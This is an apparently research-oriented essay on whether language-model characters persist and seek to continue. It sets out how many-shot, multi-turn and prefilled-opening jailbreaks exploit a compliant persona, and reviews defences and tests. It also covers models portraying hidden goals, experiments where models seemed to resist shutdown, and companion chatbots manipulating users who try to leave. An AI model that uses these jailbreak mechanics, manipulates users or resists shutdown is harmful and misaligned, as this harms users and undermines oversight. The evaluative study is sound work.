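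Interrupting conversations at different stages would test the combined account. An investigator could insert three turns of ordinary work into some conversations at turn 5 and into others at turn 25, remove the earlier text from some copies of each, and then let all the copies continue freely. If the character's interests supply the subject, the topic of consciousness should return after both interruptions, even in copies without the earlier text. If feedback supplies the intensity, it should return within a few turns in copies that keep the earlier text but build up again from the beginning in those that don't.

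## Assessing jailbreaks that rely on an established character

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safety training should prevent, such as instructions for making a weapon. Some jailbreaks depend on self-continuation. The default assistant character refuses harmful requests, so text that makes the model more likely to write as a more compliant character also makes it less likely to refuse.

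Suppose the default assistant gives a harmful answer to 1% of harmful requests, a compliant character does so for 95%, and the compliant character has a prior probability of 1%. An ideal predictor then refuses the first request about 98% of the time. If it gives a harmful answer, the probability of the compliant character rises to 49%, because the default assistant so rarely gives one, and the chance of refusing the next request drops to 53%.

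An established character may explain only part of a jailbreak's success, since a more persuasive user or a longer context could also contribute. Defenders can measure the effect of the model's earlier harmful answers by comparing runs that keep them with runs that replace them. For example, the final reply might be harmful in 60% of runs with those answers kept, 25% with neutral text in their place, and 5% with the request alone. The earlier answers would then account for 35 of the 55 percentage points that the conversation added. Replacing them with refusals would exaggerate the difference, because refusals are evidence that the model is writing as the default assistant.

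### Many examples of compliance

In 2024, Anil and colleagues described many-shot jailbreaking, in which an attacker precedes a harmful request with many examples of an assistant answering other harmful requests. As Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, recount, success grew with the number of examples along a power law:

L(n) = C / n^k

Here n is the number of examples, and L is the harmful answer's average negative log-likelihood per token, which falls as the answer becomes more probable. Each doubling of n cuts L by the same proportion. The discount in the crossover equation comes from a similar regularity.

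The text that persists is a set of answers that the model never wrote. An investigator can measure its effect by replacing the harmful examples with harmless ones of the same length. The lengths should match because Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that harmless or even meaningless text raised some open models' failure rates as much as harmful examples did.

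Another edit changes who appears to have written the example answers. A chat service can strip the official role markers from a user's text, so an attacker has to invent substitutes. Ackerman and Panickssery tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with four sets of examples. In three of them, the substitute markers alone eliminated failures on the longest prompts. As with the assign edit, the result suggests that the examples have more influence when they look like the assistant's own lines. But the user's lines lost their official markers too, so the examples may have had less influence because the whole exchange looked less like a real conversation.

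Ackerman and Panickssery also fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 conversations, including some in which a series of planted bad answers was followed by a proper reply. Earlier work had suggested that such training raises C without changing k, which would let an attacker overcome it with more examples. In Ackerman and Panickssery's tests, k also fell, in some cases to about zero, and failures almost disappeared. On one dataset, they projected that failures would return at about 256 examples, which would need four times the model's context. The training also reduced refusals of harmless requests. These results all come from one small model.

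Larger commercial models resist planted examples better. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 64% and 75% of the time on two benchmarks, but attacks on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded only about 10% of the time. The main results give these rates for 32 examples, but a later test gives Llama's 64% for 64 examples, so the exact number of examples is uncertain. There seem to be no comparable figures for the newest commercial models.

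Chen and colleagues propose adding a single example of a refusal as a defence. Putting it before the planted examples lowered the attack's success rate on Llama only from 64% to 58%, but putting it after the final request lowered the rate to 4%. Scores on ordinary tasks hardly changed, so the model evidently still answered the original request.

Judging by the effect of position, the network seems to give the latest example far more weight than two explanations of the attack imply. If the network simply added up evidence about one speaker, the order of the lines would make no difference, and one refusal would count for little against 32 harmful answers. Chen and colleagues instead describe the attack as a temporary equivalent of fine-tuning on the harmful examples, but their approximation adds the effects of harmful and safe examples together, so order makes no difference there either.

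### Gradual escalation over a conversation

A model that resists planted examples may still give in to a persistent user. Chen and colleagues also tested two attacks that work towards a harmful request over several turns. These succeeded in 36% to 100% of cases on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on the attack and the benchmark. In these attacks, the model writes the concessions itself and they remain in the context, but the attacker also adapts to them, so the higher success rates can't be attributed to the model's own lines alone.

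The conversation also preserves the subject, the user's framing and any information the model has already given. A later request may succeed because it needs only a small addition to that information. Replacing the model's concessions with neutral text removes the information too, so another version of the conversation should keep the information but attribute it to someone else. If harmful replies are just as common in that version, it didn't matter that the model itself had made the concessions.

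In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied persistent pressure in much longer conversations than most studies use. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-4-26B on two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request. A classifier labelled every reply safe or unsafe.

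| Model's reply | Conversation depth | Safe replies, across models and requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 85–100% |
| 6th | 11 | 38–61% |
| 51st | 101 | 15–44% |

Depth counts the messages from both sides after the initial request. The share of safe replies fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first reply and the sixth, then by another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier concessions reinforce later ones. They point out that the simulated user's messages generally became safer, according to the classifier's labels, while the model's replies kept getting worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have become safer too. But they acknowledge that a harmless-looking message may still pursue the original request by referring back to it.

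Salmani and Lewis's experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the model's own lines, because the adversarial user stays in the conversation throughout. The results are also averages at each depth, so they don't show whether an unsafe reply makes the next reply in the same conversation more likely to be unsafe. Salmani and Lewis say they have not established the mechanism.

Evaluators could apply the replace edit to either the model's unsafe replies or the user's messages in copies of these conversations to see which weakens refusals more. They could also continue some copies with a neutral user and then repeat the harmful request to see how long the effect lasts once the pressure stops.

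### A reply that has already begun compliantly

The first few words of a reply can be enough to set the direction of the rest. According to Marks and colleagues, when a reply opens compliantly, the network infers that the assistant is complying and continues accordingly. An investigator can test this by holding the request fixed and changing only the reply's opening words.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) ran this test in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat almost never answered their harmful requests unaided. When they began its reply with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42% of the time, and with 40 tokens, 57%. The base version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers 69% of the time. When its reply began with a refusal phrase, that rate dropped to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase.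 Pretraining had evidently taught the network to continue both refusals and harmful answers.

The probability of a harmful answer is

P(answer) = P(opening) × P(rest | opening)

Post-training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by reducing only the probability of its opening. Qi and colleagues found that the predictions of trained and base models differed mostly in the first few tokens, as we would expect if training took this shortcut. Training has little chance to correct what follows a harmful opening. Human demonstrators rarely write a reply that starts to help with a crime and then refuses, and in reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to refuse at once hardly ever generates such an opening.

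Recovery training adds the missing cases, in which a refusal follows the start of a harmful answer. Qi and colleagues used 256 examples that paired a harmful request with a refusal. In about half of the training cases, they put up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. Attacks that planted a harmful opening had succeeded 42–57% of the time, and after the training they succeeded 3–5% of the time. Scores on a general test of helpfulness fell only slightly.

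Longer openings weaken this protection. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested Gemma-2-9B after a harmful opening of 500 tokens.

| Defence | Refusal or detection rate, across four benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 0–1% |
| Recovery training | 47–61% |
| Marker for a new assistant turn, inserted partway through the reply | 79–94% |
| Classifier that reads the network's activations at that marker | 99.7–100% |

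Recovery training was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained model on ordinary instructions for 50 steps cut its refusal rate after a 100-token opening from 90% to 10%. Claude Sonnet 4 refused less than 25% of the time after a 100-token opening. With the marker inserted, it refused more than 95% of the time, even after 500 tokens.

The marker's success limits how much the compliant opening can explain. The harmful text was still in the context, so if it had led the network to infer that a compliant character was speaking, that character should have continued into the new turn. Much of the persistence therefore seems to come from the reply being unfinished. Another possibility is that the network infers a compliant speaker, but post-training has made refusals at the start of a turn so likely that they override the inference.

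A defender can quickly test whether a failure depends on the unfinished reply by inserting a new turn marker and checking whether the failure disappears. In the conversations in Salmani and Lewis, safety declined even though every reply started a new turn, so the user's pressure, the model's concessions or both must have persisted across turns.

### Examples combined with defensive instructions

If compliant examples can sustain a harmful character, examples of safe behaviour might strengthen the default assistant. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. They compared a system prompt that describes the model as a safe assistant with one that gives it the task of answering safely. They added three example exchanges to each prompt, either ordinary questions with answers or refusals of harmful requests,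 and then ran six kinds of jailbreak.

On Wang and colleagues' main benchmark, adding examples raised the share of safe replies by up to 4.5 percentage points with the role prompt and lowered it by up to 21.2 points with the task prompt. They argue that examples reinforce the identity in a role prompt but draw attention away from a task. If they are right about role prompts, the examples there are a case of self-continuation that favours the assistant.

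The evidence for reinforcement is weaker than the paper's averages make it appear. Wang and colleagues report an average safety gain of about 2 points with the role prompt, but that average leaves out a model in reasoning mode that became 5 to 13 points less safe. Their average loss of 7 to 9 points with the task prompt includes that model. When the role prompt average covers the same five models, the change is +0.1 points for ordinary examples and −0.9 for refusals.

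Across all four benchmarks, the average changes were −0.6 and −0.9 points with the role prompt and −3.0 and −4.0 with the task prompt. Results varied widely between models and benchmarks, with standard deviations of 3 to 8 points. Examples seem to weaken a role prompt less than a task prompt, but there is little sign that they generally strengthen a role prompt. The attention explanation is also incomplete, because additional text should compete for attention with a role prompt too.

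The position of the examples may explain part of the disappointing result. Wang and colleagues put their refusals before the jailbreak, and Chen and colleagues found that a refusal near the start of the prompt barely helped. A developer who adds examples to a defensive prompt should test the two together in the exact order they will be used, particularly with a reasoning model.

### Attacks that disrupt the model without changing its character

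Some jailbreaks are hard to explain as a change of character. Researchers have used optimisation to find near-gibberish strings that make models comply with harmful requests. Marks and colleagues think such a string exploits a fault in the network, which still simulates the same assistant, but badly. They compare this to making a character in a story behave differently by getting him drunk. They doubt that the network treats the string as evidence of a more compliant assistant.

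Persistence may still account for much of the harm, because these strings often work by producing a compliant opening. Recovery training by Qi and colleagues reduced the success rate of optimised strings from 37% to 18% on one benchmark and from 66% to 19% on another. The training targeted what the model writes after a bad opening, so the opening probably contributed a good deal to the attacks' success. But the training also included immediate refusals, which may have made the bad opening itself less likely.

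An investigator can separate the two effects by deleting the string but keeping the opening it produced, then restoring the string and replacing the opening with a neutral one. If the harmful answer continues after the first edit but not the second, the string mattered mainly because it produced the opening. If the answer continues only while the string is present, the string must be interfering with the rest of the reply too.

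Zhang and colleagues' activation classifier could detect harmful content even while the model was complying. A network that writes a convincing villain also has to represent his plans as harmful, so this result doesn't show which character is speaking or whether the default assistant was still there.

Asking unrelated questions in a separate copy of the conversation is more informative. A new character should also show in the model's tone, its stated values or its description of itself. If these stay the same and only the refusals disappear, a change of character is less likely. The cause may be a fault in the network, but the default assistant may also have given in to pressure.

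## Deciding what would count as a goal of continuing

If a character asks a user not to close the window and the user stays for another hour, it is tempting to conclude that something in the system wanted the conversation to go on. Almost any persistent character will produce a line that looks purposeful in hindsight, so an investigator should decide what would justify this conclusion before reading the transcripts. People who say that a character has a goal of continuing may mean any of four claims:

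- The character's lines happen to prolong it.
- The text portrays the character as wanting to continue.
- The character's lines change depending on what would prolong it.
- The network favours lines because they prolong the character, beyond what a faithful portrayal requires.

A positive S is enough to show that the lines happen to prolong the character, and feedback alone can produce it. Portrayals of a character that wants to continue are also easy to find, but they are weak evidence about the network. Marks and colleagues began a reply by Claude Opus 4 with an unfinished thought about not revealing its secret goal. The model completed the thought with "making paperclips" and then planned how to hide this goal. They find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded the goal, which is a stock example from stories about dangerous AI. Fictional computers also plead not to be switched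 off, so a chatbot's plea may come from fiction too.

### How a portrayal can imitate a preference

Suppose the ferry scene says that the engineer is lonely and dreads being left alone. A touchy passenger will leave if the engineer is rude, and a bored one will leave if he is polite. A network that writes lonely men well will make him polite to the touchy passenger and rude to the bored one. His lines depend on what keeps the scene going, but the network has only predicted what such a man would say.

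The difference appears when the portrayal changes. If the scene says that the engineer wants to be left alone, a neutral network should have him drive both passengers away. A network that favours his continuation should have him keep them more often than a man who wants solitude would. The network therefore counts as having a preference only if its characters act to continue more often than their portrayal explains, even when they are indifferent to continuing or want to stop. This excess must also depend on what would prolong the character, because an assistant that ends every reply with an offer of further help may prolong many conversations out of habit.

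A character's survival in the story is different from the continuation of his lines. An engineer on a sinking ferry who wants to live will run for the lifeboat, even though that ends the conversation. If he stays below to talk, he will get more lines but drown. For a character who knows he is a chatbot, survival and further text are nearly the same thing, so ordinary fiction is better for distinguishing the two.

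### Scoring a goal against simpler descriptions

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, treat the question as a comparison between two kinds of description. A "device" description maps inputs directly to outputs, and an "agent" description names a goal and assumes that the system mostly picks the best action for it. With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = M(agent) / [M(agent) + M(device)]

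where each M is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the descriptions of that kind. They applied this to a triangle moving around a grid. When it went straight to a balloon, the agent description was ahead by almost 1,000 to 1. When it followed the walls, the device description won easily, although an observer might have thought that the triangle wanted to avoid walls.

The method can be applied to the engineer by giving him ten replies to each kind of passenger. The device description has a separate unknown rate of rudeness for each kind. The agent description has one goal, keeping the passenger, and one unknown rate of choosing the line that does so. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, a particular sequence with k choices of one sort out of n has probability

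k!(n − k)! / (n + 1)!

For 8 out of 10 this is 1/495, so the device description gives each of the engineers described below a probability of (1/495)², or 1/245,025. The agent description gives 1/101,745 for the engineer who adjusts and 1/3,879,876 for the one who is rude from habit.

| Engineer (invented) | Replies that keep a touchy passenger | Replies that keep a bored passenger | Probability of "agent" | Goal-directedness score |
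|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude from habit | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6% | 0 |
| Adjusts to the passenger | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 71% | 0.19 |

The 71% is modest because "be polite to touchy people and rude to bored ones" is also a simple rule. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which is about as simple to describe with a rule as with a goal. Adding more kinds of passenger helps much more than adding replies. At the same rates, 100 replies would favour the agent description by about 5 to 1 if they were spread over two kinds of passenger, and by about 16,000 to 1 if they were spread over ten.

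The last column uses a measure from MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. For a single choice, it assumes that a system with utility U picks each line with probability

P(line | situation) ∝ exp(β × U(line, situation))

and finds the value of β that best predicts the actual choices. The score is the average log probability of those choices under this model, minus their log probability under random choice. Their example is a mouse that goes towards cheese 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is. It scores 0.19, and a mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. The engineer who adjusts is in the same position as the first mouse. The habitually rude engineer keeps only half of his passengers, so the best β is zero and his score is zero.

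But his score depends on the mix of passengers. If they were all bored, his habit would keep 80% of them and he would score 0.19 without adjusting to anyone. The investigator would also mistake ordinary feedback for a goal by scoring him on whether his next reply is rude, because a rude line always makes another more likely. MacDermott and colleagues warn that scoring a language model on its own output text would not be very insightful. The outcome should depend on something outside the character's lines, such as whether the passenger stays, and the test should include situations where being in character drives the passenger away.

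The score is also unsigned, so an engineer who drives away 80% of both kinds of passenger gets 0.19 too. Recorded conversations are not enough to calculate it, because the investigator has to know what would have followed the lines the character didn't choose.

Even a high score does not show what the goal is ultimately for. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a decision affects a final outcome only through an intermediate one, the decision must score at least as high on the intermediate outcome as on the final one. A system that keeps a character going solely to hold the user's attention could therefore look as if its final goal were to continue the character.

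Both measures test whether the character's lines depend on what would prolong it. Neither distinguishes a network that favours continuation from one that faithfully writes a lonely engineer, so the comparison across portrayals is still necessary. A high score also doesn't prove that the network plans. Orseau and colleagues point out that one of the networks in the Go program AlphaGo plays well without searching ahead, and that "it wants to win" is still the simplest description of it.

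### When training rewards steering

Pretraining never feeds the network's guesses back to it, so it doesn't reward steering later text. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, classify this as a case with no incentive to influence future inputs. They distinguish it from a hidden incentive, where influencing future inputs would improve performance but the learning method doesn't teach the system to do so.

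Reinforcement learning on conversations can create an incentive to continue, depending on how it counts the reward. Suppose a goodbye earns 9 points and ends the conversation, while a cliffhanger earns 7 and leads to three more replies worth 7 each. Scoring each reply separately favours the goodbye, 9 to 7, as does averaging the scores over the conversation, but adding them up favours the cliffhanger, 28 to 9. A reward for engagement, such as the length of the conversation or the user's return the next day, more directly encourages steering.

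An incentive to prolong conversations differs from an incentive to prolong a character. Marks and colleagues describe a simple mechanism that training for engagement might produce, in which the network keeps estimating how bored the user is and switches to another character when boredom seems likely. The system would act as if it wanted the user's attention, even if none of its characters did. Whenever the user lost interest, keeping the conversation going would mean dropping the current character.

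A developer who scores only single replies can still introduce the incentive by accident. In one test by Krueger and colleagues, a program repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by one point in the next. The programs were supposed to maximize only the current round's score, and with ordinary training they learned to defect. The researchers then trained many copies in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this change, the programs often learned to cooperate, because those that had cooperated earlier had better scores at selection time. By analogy, a company that trains on single replies but releases whichever version keeps users longest is also selecting for steering.

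Cooperation also arose without selection. In three of five runs, a program that learned the average immediate reward of each move cooperated 80–90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its previous move, it mostly saw cooperation after cooperation, which earns 0, and defection after defection, which earns −0.5. It therefore attributed the benefits of the previous move to the current one. A rater who has enjoyed twenty friendly replies might similarly overrate the next friendly one, and so reward a character for having been consistent.

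These were tiny programs in settings the researchers built to include the incentive, so the results show that the failure is possible, not that language models have it. As a remedy, the researchers proposed rotating the programs between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier moves. This greatly reduced the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

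### Predictions that change what they predict

A predictor can influence its future data without being rewarded for it. Suppose a website forecasts the share of a town that will visit the beach on Saturday, and people like to go where others go. If the forecast is p, the actual share is 0.2 + 0.6p. The site first forecasts 20%, then uses each week's result as its next forecast, so its forecasts rise to 32%, 39%, 44% and eventually 50%. At 50% the forecast is exactly right, and the site has helped to create the crowd it predicts, although its procedure doesn't search for forecasts that have this effect.

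This is a serious objection to treating prediction as harmless by definition. A more capable forecaster that modelled people's reactions to its forecasts might forecast 50% immediately, which is closer to choosing an outcome. A goal would be easier to recognise if several different forecasts could each come true because they were made. The simple procedure stops at whichever of these it reaches first, whereas a system that sought to minimise its error would steer towards the one that made people most predictable.

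The beach example depends on the forecast affecting the data, which can't happen in a single round of pretraining on fixed text. But it can happen more slowly between rounds, because people post what chatbots write and developers train later models on the web. An argument based on active inference, a theory of the brain, relies on this slower effect. In that theory, a brain reduces its prediction errors both by revising its beliefs and by acting to make its predictions come true. According to the argument, a language model trained on text that earlier models influenced begins to do both. For example, if a model finds a good way to explain a formula, the explanation may spread through blogs and papers, and the next round of training will reinforce it.

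Characters could spread in the same way. Marks and colleagues note that information about earlier chatbots already appears to influence the characters current assistants play. The active-inference argument is therefore right that earlier models produced some of the supposedly fixed training text, and a character can continue from one generation of models to the next.

However, the loop requires only feedback. While a network trains on a given collection of text, the training doesn't reward any line for its effect on the next collection. The loop can still select among characters. Those that people frequently copy become more common in later training data, and a character that asks people to copy it might do especially well, much as a chain letter spreads without having a goal. Continuous training on a model's own recent conversations would shorten the loop and create an incentive to influence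 future data, as in the tests by Krueger and colleagues. Whether the model learned to act on that incentive would depend on the training method.

### Where a preference could be located

In the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The model leaves open whether anything besides the character has goals, and Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this that make different predictions about self-continuation.

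If the network is the neutral simulator that Janus described, all goals belong to characters. A character who wants to continue may scheme to do so, and one who wants to leave will leave about as often as similar people do in human writing. The informal post *hopeful hypothesis the persona jukebox* gives a reason to doubt that simulated characters will carry out long schemes. A human schemer can invent one plan and follow it, but a network that draws one token at a time has to estimate which first steps would fit the many plans the character might have, which is much harder. This objection is weaker when a model writes out its reasoning, because that reasoning can specify one plan before the character acts.

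Post-training may also add a selector, a fairly crude mechanism that chooses which character speaks. Marks and colleagues show how a selector could produce behaviour that no character intends. Suppose a network can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If training requires ignorance of the 2024 Olympics, the network can switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up, so the system conceals information without either character lying. A selector could likewise keep bringing back a character that has no wish to continue. Marks and colleagues expect the selector's apparent goal to be predictable from what post-training rewarded, and to generalise poorly to very different situations.

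A more worrying possibility is that there is an agent behind the character. This could be the network itself, with goals unlike any human's, or a second human-like character playing the assistant. Such an agent could distort every character it plays, and the test with differently motivated engineers should detect this. But it would have no reason to protect the assistant for the assistant's own sake, and would drop it if that served the agent better, so the assistant's persistence is poor evidence for such an agent.

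Marks and colleagues offer some evidence against a strong version of this view. Outside the chat format, post-trained models mostly continue text as base models do. Given a bare request for a poem about cats, Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a code file and completed the file. Another result is harder to explain as pure prediction. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model likes and a harmful one it dislikes. When heads meant the task it likes, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions of the message, it clearly favoured the preferred task, while its base model was typically close to even.

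The preference appeared in the user's words rather than the assistant's, which is the form that evidence for a preference in the network should take. But this preference could arise without a hidden agent. The assistant's traits may have carried over to other speakers, or the network may have learned to predict texts in which events go the assistant's way. The coin also decided between tasks, not whether a character would continue.

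The last possibility is that the network writes as the author of a story with its own direction. Marks and colleagues compare this to the television series *Breaking Bad*, whose likeable hero gradually becomes a criminal because the plot leads there, though he doesn't plan to. A character could similarly persist because the plot still requires him, or die at the climax however much he wants to live. On this view, his persistence should change when the text indicates that the final chapter has begun, even if his wishes and situation stay the same.

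Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is correct. Their main reason for expecting goals to belong to characters is that post-training rewards behaviour that a human-like character could plausibly show, and adapting a character the network can already play is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But networks have learned superhuman chess through reinforcement learning without human examples, so longer post-training might produce goals that belong to no character. Marks and colleagues' impression, which is not based on measurement, is that their model did not become less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

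A character's wish could also become a preference in the network. A commenter on the jukebox post suggests that a character who understands the situation better than the rest of the network might gain control over which characters the network plays. The post's author agrees, but only if the system has access to itself from outside, for example by running commands that modify its own parameters. A neutral simulator with that access could write a character who wants to continue, and the character's actions could change the network so that it favours him. An investigator therefore needs to know what a character's output can affect, as well as what it contains.

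## Running tests that separate goals from feedback

The feedback and goal explanations predict different behaviour in at least five situations. Each test needs a control, because a line that seems to protect a character often has a simpler cause.

| Change to the conversation | Feedback explanation | Goal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The character learns that a topic would end its scene | It avoids the topic about as often as one that would end somebody else's scene | It avoids the topic more often |
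| Its usual way of keeping the user stops working | It repeats the habit, or its other habits fill the gap in their usual proportions | It turns to whatever still works |
| It can end the conversation | It leaves about as often as people in similar texts do | It leaves less often than that |
| Neutral text replaces its earlier lines | It fades to the level that the system prompt and the parameters sustain | It finds a way back |
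| The model writes the user's turn | The user reacts as such a person would | The user says things that keep the character going |

Replacing the character's lines and having the network write the user's turn can reveal only a goal that belongs to the network. A goal that belonged to the character would disappear with its lines and couldn't affect the user's turn. Running five tests raises the risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 23%, so the investigator should decide beforehand which results would count as evidence.

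### A topic that ends the scene

Suppose the prompt warns the ferry engineer that his scene will end if he discusses the ship's insurance, and the passenger then asks about it. The investigator runs 200 of these conversations, and another 200 in which the same topic would instead end a cook's scene elsewhere on the ship. A judge model is given only the question and the reply, and classifies whether the engineer avoided the subject. The second row of the table covers the same experiment with an engineer who wants to be left alone.

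| Engineer (invented numbers) | Avoids the topic when it ends his scene | Avoids the topic when it ends the cook's scene | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No stated wish | 60 of 200 (30%) | 34 of 200 (17%) | 13, plus or minus 8 |
| Wants to be left alone | 24 of 200 (12%) | 36 of 200 (18%) | −6, plus or minus 7 |

The margin of error for the first row is

1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/200 + 0.17 × 0.83/200) ≈ 0.08

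The engineer avoided the topic 30% of the time when his own scene would end and 17% of the time when the cook's would. Some avoidance is expected in both cases, because people usually mention that a topic has a consequence because they want someone to avoid it. Only the 13-point difference depends on whose scene would end, and the investigator couldn't have measured it without the cook.

The two warnings also differ in that only one is about the engineer. Another set of conversations, in which the topic merely changes the music in his scene, would show whether he avoids any subject that the prompt connects with him. The investigator should also vary the topic, because the engineer may have other reasons to avoid talking about insurance, and the margin of error covers only random sampling from one prompt.

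Even a reliable difference of 13 points is consistent with a scripted wish to continue. Characters in fiction who learn they are about to vanish generally try to prevent it, and a network that predicts fiction well will write the engineer the same way. The network can therefore give the engineer a wish to continue even when the text doesn't state one.

In the example, portraying the engineer who wants to be left alone changes the result by 19 points, with a margin of about 11. This suggests that the network is mostly writing the man in the prompt, though it may also have a weaker preference of its own. If a faithful portrayal of him would have produced a difference of −15 points, the observed −6 would include a shift of 9 points towards continuing. To estimate the faithful figure, the investigator could have people write his replies to the same prompts.

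Another version puts the rule in a note from the story's writers that the engineer can't have read. A network that keeps track of what he knows should then have him avoid the topic equally often, whichever scene the topic ends. But networks sometimes let characters know things mentioned only in the prompt, so the note should also contain a harmless secret, such as the passenger's middle name. If the engineer uses the name, his avoidance of the topic proves little.

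Some models have also appeared to resist shutdown in experiments, but critics say this could be because the instructions didn't make clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown took priority.

### Farewells in companion chatbots

Companion chatbots are the most familiar characters that seem unwilling to let a conversation end. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play users on six companion apps and collected 200 farewells per app. The simulated user said goodbye after four exchanges, and two of the researchers judged whether the chatbot's reply was manipulative.

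On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies hinted at something the user would miss, or described grabbing the user's arm. The sixth app, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

The difference may reflect product design. The five apps earn more when people stay longer, while Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. But this is weak evidence, because Flourish is only one app and its model and character also differ from the others. De Freitas and colleagues leave open whether developers' prompts, optimisation or fine-tuning produces the behaviour.

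The characters tested on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai were picked at random from popular ones, which suggests a further explanation. Clingy characters may become popular because they hold people's attention. If so, users' choices would select for persistence even if no model had a goal.

The tactics also keep people talking when researchers assign them at random. In an experiment with 1,161 participants, De Freitas and colleagues fixed the companion's reply to the farewell in advance, using replies taken from the apps. After a neutral goodbye, people stayed 16 seconds and sent 0.23 messages on average. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. So when a line keeps a user talking, that isn't evidence that the system selected it for that purpose.

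In a later experiment, the teasing reply worked about equally well after 5 and 15 minutes of conversation. The app replies came after only four exchanges. Neither result suggests that the behaviour needs a long history, so farewell tactics are a poor example of a character gradually reinforcing itself.

Moore and colleagues found that certain messages, such as claims of sentience, were correlated with longer conversations. These correlations are no better evidence of a goal, even though the analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came.

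### Blocking the usual way of persisting

A better test is to block the character's usual method and measure what replaces it. Suppose that when a user says goodbye, a companion asks a question 50% of the time, hints at a secret 10% of the time, appeals to guilt 10% of the time and says goodbye the other 30%. If the investigator blocks questions and the other replies keep their proportions, the companion will hint at a secret 20% of the time, appeal to guilt 20% of the time and say goodbye 60% of the time.

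Removing one option is enough to explain why secrets and guilt together have doubled from 20% to 40%. If the character had the goal of keeping the user, the rise would be larger and would favour whichever method works.

Forbidding questions in the prompt may imply that the user dislikes pressure, or may bring questions to mind, so it would be cleaner to leave the prompt alone and change the simulated user. In half of the conversations, the user ignores questions but keeps talking when offered secrets. In the other half, the user ignores secrets but keeps talking when asked questions. A character acting from habit will use roughly the same mixture of questions and secrets with both users, while one pursuing a goal will learn which method works with each.

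Ordinary feedback could produce some of this adjustment. If a secret leads to a lively exchange, that exchange stays in the context and the network may continue its pattern. The two kinds of user should therefore write replies of similar length and warmth, differing only in whether they say they will stay. The investigator should also repeat the test with a character who wants the user to leave, since a well-written clingy character would notice what makes the user stay.

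*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) lists engagement hooks that a judge model can use for scoring. They include cliffhangers, unfinished business that gives the user a reason to return, guilt about the user's absence and phrases such as "I'm always here for you". The list covers only hooks the user hasn't asked for, and it makes an exception for users who request a chatty companion. These exclusions are sensible for judging whether a product behaves well. A test for goals should count requested hooks too and compare the totals across conditions, because we can't tell from a request for company why the system chose a particular line.

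### Letting the character leave

A chatbot normally has to reply to every message it receives, so the fact that it stays in a conversation isn't evidence of whether it would leave if it could. In the self-play experiments with Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the copies kept answering each other's goodbyes, but each had to write something.

When Anthropic let copies of Claude Opus 4 end their conversations with each other, the copies usually did so after about seven turns, before the spiritual stage. By then they had thanked each other at length, and they typically brought the conversation to a natural close. In *Claude Finds God*, an interview about this work, Bowman and Fish describe a similar order of events when the copies can't leave. The conversation reaches a natural stopping point, the copies express gratitude for it, and the spiritual language takes over only after that. The later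 stage may therefore be what the model writes when it has to keep producing text after the conversation is finished.

This is fairly good evidence against a general drive to keep talking, but weaker evidence about the spiritual character, because the copies left before that character appeared. An investigator could offer the exit for the first time at turn 25, when the character is well established, and give a control group an equally easy option that only changes the subject. If the control group took its option as often as the other copies took the exit, the copies might be using whatever the prompt had just mentioned.

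Anthropic also let Opus 4 leave conversations with 850 simulated users in 18 categories, and compared how often it left before turn 7 across categories. It left most often when users asked for harmful or sexual content or for help with privacy violations, and least often during coding, legal advice and explanations of concepts. This pattern fits the assistant's portrayal as someone who likes useful work and dislikes causing harm. If the assistant had a goal of continuing, the exits would be hard to explain unless an aversion to harmful requests outweighed that goal.

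Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025) studied departures on a larger scale in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*. They had three open models reply to every user message in real conversations between people and ChatGPT. The models could leave by calling a software tool, writing a set phrase or saying yes to a direct question about leaving. They left between 0.28% and 32% of the conversations, depending on the model and the method.

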